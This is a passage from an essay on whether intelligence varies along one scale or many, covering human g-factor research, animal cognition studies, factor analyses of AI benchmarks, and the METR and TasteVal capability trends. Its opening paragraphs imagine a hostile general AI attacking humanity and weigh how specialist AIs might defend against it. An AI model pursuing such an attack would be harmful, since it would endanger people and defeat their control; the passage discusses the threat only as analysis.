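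Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any general intelligence, and takes some comfort in this. People might then use specialised AIs to defend themselves against a general one. But suppose a hostile general AI divides 30 units of computing equally among three abilities it could use to attack us. A defender with 30 units could build a specialist that easily beats it at one ability, but the AI could attack with another. To beat it at all three, the defender would need three specialists with more than 10 units each, or more than 30 units in total.

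The defender would also have to know which three abilities to prepare for. Kaura thinks an AI's plans might be too alien for us to know which specialists we needed. We would also have to make sense of what the specialists told us, and Kaura expects people to build a general AI to do that.

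## Do tests of people, animals and AI models show one scale or many?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why Kaura doubted that abilities compete. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904, after comparing schoolchildren's results in subjects such as classics, mathematics and music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many other sets of tests. This pattern is the best evidence for the scalar view, at least for people.

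### The general factor in people

Spearman thought that performance on every test depends on a single quantity, which he called *g*, and an ability specific to that test. Psychologists now use "general factor" for the statistic that summarises how scores rise and fall together, whatever the cause.

Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who outscores another person on one test has only about a 60% chance of outscoring them on a second.

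The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 10. The component's share comes from adding a test's own variance to its correlations with the other nine:

1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and 3.7 ÷ 10 = 37%.

Each of the nine remaining components captures only 7%, so the first stands out clearly. Factor analysis, a related method, leaves out variation specific to each test and would put the common factor at 30%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

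Real figures for people are about this size. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of primates, puts the general factor's share at about 40% in humans, and Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, put it at about half. The rest doesn't follow the general factor, so two people with the same overall score can have quite different profiles.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the general factor is also a property of a group and doesn't measure how general any one mind is. If everyone in a town could solve every problem on every test, their scores wouldn't differ, so there would be no correlations between tests and no general factor.

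### Three ways to get the same correlations

A strong general factor doesn't require a single mechanism. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. In his sampling model, the mind has many small elements and each test uses some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same elements.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but growth in one promotes growth in others. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what she reads, and she learns more words by reading. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the others.

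All three explanations can produce exactly the correlations in the example.

| Explanation | How ten tests come to correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 30% of the variation in each test comes from the same quantity |
| Sampling | The mind has 1,000 independent elements and each test uses 300 at random, so two tests share about 90, and 90 ÷ 300 = 0.3 |
| Mutualism | Each of ten unrelated abilities gets a boost equal to 6% of the level of every other ability |

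The first component captures 37% of the variance in each case, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, just as we couldn't tell the two multiplication programs apart from their correct products. To find out, we would have to interfere with the mind or watch it develop. Damage to a single general ability should lower all ten scores, whereas damage to one of Thomson's elements would affect only about three. If mutualism is right, the correlations should strengthen as the abilities grow.

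Someone who holds the architectural view can therefore accept everything psychologists have measured about the general factor. Those measurements show that one number is a fair summary of the differences between people, but not that people have a single mechanism for intelligence, or that an octopus with different mechanisms would fit on the same scale.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the general factor in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* and proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He argued that most mental tests sample only language and logic, so their agreement with one another proves little about the other five.

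Gardner relied less on test scores than on cases where a person's abilities differ sharply. A stroke can take away someone's speech but leave their musical skill, and some children are prodigies at one thing and ordinary at everything else. This is good evidence that the brain has separate parts, but it doesn't contradict the correlations between test scores. Similarly, a rich town tends to have both good schools and good hospitals, but a fire can close the hospital without harming the schools.

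Beth Visser and colleagues tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each intelligence, including the naturalist intelligence he had added later. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding other people all drew substantially on a general factor, while the tests of musical and bodily skill drew on it much less. The results partly support Gardner's long list of abilities, but several of his intelligences are less independent than the word "separate" suggests.

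### Ranking species

The correlations among people's test scores come from a single species, whose members share nearly all their mental machinery. Ranking whole species, as the ladder of nature does, requires different evidence.

William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the idea of a ladder of animal intelligence in a 1969 paper subtitled *Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. They examined how psychologists chose animals to compare, without doing an experiment of their own. Many psychologists would test animals such as a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey, and treat the results as steps in the evolution of intelligence. But these animals are cousins, not ancestors and descendants, so a rise in their scores can't show how one ability grew out of another. The paper recommended following actual lines of descent and distinguishing between traits inherited from a common ancestor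 and traits that evolved independently.

Somebody could still rank living animals by their test scores without making any claim about history. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed experiments on learning in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. An animal might fail a test because it couldn't see the difference between two objects, didn't much want the reward, or couldn't easily make the response. He thought humans were an exception because of language.

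Experiments on rats show why he was cautious. In one standard test, an animal learns which of two objects hides food, then gets a new pair. After many pairs, a good learner needs only one try to find out which new object hides food. When the objects differed in appearance, monkeys did well and rats did poorly, which looked like a difference in intelligence. But in 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats odours instead, and the rats learned far faster. A ranking based on the visual test would have reflected eyesight as well as learning.

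Macphail's conclusion is hard to refute, though, because we can always suggest another reason for an animal's failure. It is also easy to misread, because if nobody has shown that a goldfish and a monkey differ in intelligence, they may be equal or the tests may be too crude. His view implies a strange scale, with every other vertebrate at one point, people at another, and a gap between them.

### General factors within animal species

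Some psychologists compare species across many tests and find that species that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, warns that such correlations may not come from a common mental mechanism. A species that is calmer in laboratories than another will probably do better on every test, even if the tests have no mental ability in common. The paper therefore recommends comparing individuals within a species, as psychologists do with people.

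Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed both kinds of comparison in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They concluded that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but they wanted more tests, particularly in primates, before anyone treated a statistical factor as a real ability. They thought the evidence best supported a mixture in which some specialised skills develop by themselves and others are learned and then become automatic, in proportions that vary by species.

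Researchers have reported general factors in a range of animals. These factors account for 23–44% of the variance in mice, according to *A Modular Mind?*. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* also lists dogs, non-human primates and some birds, and Flaim and Blaisdell found evidence of a similar structure in pigeons.

These percentages are similar to those for people, but animal studies are usually small, and chance can produce a general factor in a small study. If 20 animals took ten unrelated tests, the first component would typically capture about a quarter of the variance, because some tests would correlate by chance. Researchers can check for this with a parallel analysis, which compares the real components with those from random data of the same size.

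A larger collection of results suggests that the correlations are weak. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of 0.185. If every pair of ten tests had that correlation, the first component would explain about 27% of the variance, compared with 37% if the correlation were 0.3.

Even a general factor of the same size might have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the suggestion that animals do well on these tests mainly by learning associations, whereas people are more likely to look for a rule. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* calls the common factor in dogs "presently only a statistical construct" and looks for independent support for it, such as a link with how readily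 a dog explores new things. So a border collie and a professor might each score high on their own species' general factor, but the two scores would not show how far apart they are.

### Factor analyses of AI models

AI researchers have borrowed these methods, treating each language model as a test-taker and using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers, as the tests.

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. But these factors were related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51. Comprehension correlated more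 strongly, at 0.70, with the logarithm of the number of parameters in the model, so one reason some models did well on many tasks was their size.

Two studies from 2024 support a general factor more strongly. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests. They couldn't group the tests by the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but they could fit a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 80 models on eight benchmarks and found that one component captured about 80% of the variance in scores, and three captured 97%.

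Those models were much weaker than today's. The newer analyses are *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers more tasks than most, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | A general factor and one other |
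| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | about 80 | 8 | First component has about 80% of the variance |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025 | 60 | 44 | Several distinct skills |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |

The two studies that found the largest general factors used few tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used 44 tasks, so it could split broad abilities like "language understanding" into narrower ones, such as handling long documents. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its 75% figure partly to its tests, many of which measure much the same thing.

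The research group Epoch AI relies on a general factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so the first is three units more capable than the second. Epoch fits all capabilities and difficulties together, which lets it compare models that never took the same test.

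A single number describes AI models as a group quite well, and rather better than it describes people. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and it is 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. At a correlation of 0.73, a model that beats another on one benchmark has roughly a 77% chance of beating it on a second, compared with 60% for the people in the earlier example.

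AI benchmark scores don't fit a single scale perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variance in scores. Models that score high on a second, smaller component are relatively good at operating a computer and working through long jobs, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

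### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

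In the deep world, a model that got better at mathematics would also get better at running a business, while in the contingent world somebody would have to collect business data and train the model on it. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The choice of models also strengthens the correlations. Benchmark samples often include models released several years apart, and the newer ones are larger, had more training and do better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate because scores on both rise with release date, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. If two benchmarks each correlated with release date at 0.85 and had nothing else in common, they would still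 correlate with each other at about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85). Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figure and expects benchmarks to agree less when they cover only models released close together.

Test designers' choices also affect the results. A benchmark that every model fails, or every model passes, shows no differences between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on measuring AI, points out that designers therefore aim for tests that separate current models from slightly better ones. As a result, we learn most about the abilities in which models are currently improving.

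A common factor among such models is very weak evidence about the space of possible minds, because nearly all of the models are large neural networks of similar design, trained first on similar text and then on similar tasks. Suppose we instead tested ten specialised programs, such as a chess program, a route planner and a face recogniser, and each scored 1 on its own task and 0 on the other nine. Scores on any two tasks would have a negative correlation of −1/9, and there would be no general factor. Chess programs and route planners exist too, so whether AI shows one scale or many depends partly on which AIs we sample. No one has a representative sample of possible minds, because it would have to include minds that don't exist.

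### Very good and very bad at once

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a theory of human abilities to build a profile for AI. The profile covers ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. A total of 100% represents the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

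GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so its total would be at least as high under any weighting. How far it falls short of the adult depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for 40% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 38%. Each area also has a maximum score, so the total doesn't measure ability beyond the human standard. An AI that does school mathematics well and one that solves a famous open problem both get 10 out of 10 in mathematics.

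Models also perform unevenly within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own agents completed an estimated 46% of AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, a contrast Udinmwen (2026) also stresses in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

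Success rates of 79% and 25% don't by themselves refute the scalar view, because serving models might just be harder. By the formula behind Epoch's index, with α = 1 for both kinds of task, it would have to be 2.4 units harder. The scalar view has a problem only if two minds find different tasks hard. If engineers at OpenAI succeeded equally often at both tasks, for example, no single ranking of difficulty would fit both them and the agents.

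Tests that give the same tasks to models and people provide better evidence. The evaluation organisation METR published an update on such tests in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models did much better at coding, probably because of how they are trained. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its proof is correct, but nobody has an automatic check for a good research direction.

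We would expect this unevenness from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence. It also fits the contingent world, because models are best at what developers can train most cheaply. But the unevenness can shrink. A weakness caused by a missing reward may disappear once someone invents the reward, while fixing one caused by a missing mechanism, such as a way to store new memories, may require a change of design.

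### Exponential gains, and on what scale

Kelly also wrote in 2017 that no measure showed AI improving exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as money does at compound interest. Kelly had asked AI experts for evidence, and they told him they had no measure of intelligence.

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of software task at which an AI model succeeds half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, or a factor of 8 a year. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025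 much better than a straight line does.

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR finds similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messier tasks. By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the test to measure accurately, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

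Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure something closer to judgement, the ability to choose good experiments. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI programmer ran all the experiments so that coding skill wouldn't affect the score. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one specialised chip.

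Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is how many times less computing a model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

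Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. On this measure, models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or grown about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration. Both measures grow exponentially, but at very different rates.

They differ because research has diminishing returns. Suppose the best expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.5, because the expert reached that score in half the time. A later model that reaches 1.0 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles, although the final score rises by only about 5%.

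Individual systems also had uneven profiles. The best human researchers first repeated the same experiment to see how much the result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, otherwise among the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a really new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

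So Kelly's statement now needs qualification. But METR's data start in 2019 and TasteVal's in 2023, so they don't prove he was wrong when he wrote it.

He could also object that hours and multipliers are not units of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* develops this objection. If four models can do tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, their progress curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours but forms a straight line when plotted in doublings, much as Einstein's distance from the village idiot depended on the scale. According to the essay, if hours were the true units of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

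Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line, but its units come from the formula used to calculate it. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale. Even the relative sizes of the gaps between models depend on assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Similarly, psychologists defined the 15 IQ points between 85 and 100 as equal to the 15 between 130 and 145, but nobody has found that the two gaps represent the same amount of intelligence.

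This objection is sound, but it rules out Kelly's evidence as well as his opponents'. If no scale can show that intelligence is growing exponentially, then the lack of such a scale in 2017 was no sign that AI was improving slowly. People can still use the measures to estimate how soon an AI could do a particular job, provided they apply them only to that job. A hospital might measure how often an AI misses a tumour, and a software company might measure how long a task it can safely hand over to one. In both cases, the people relying on the answer already understand the units.
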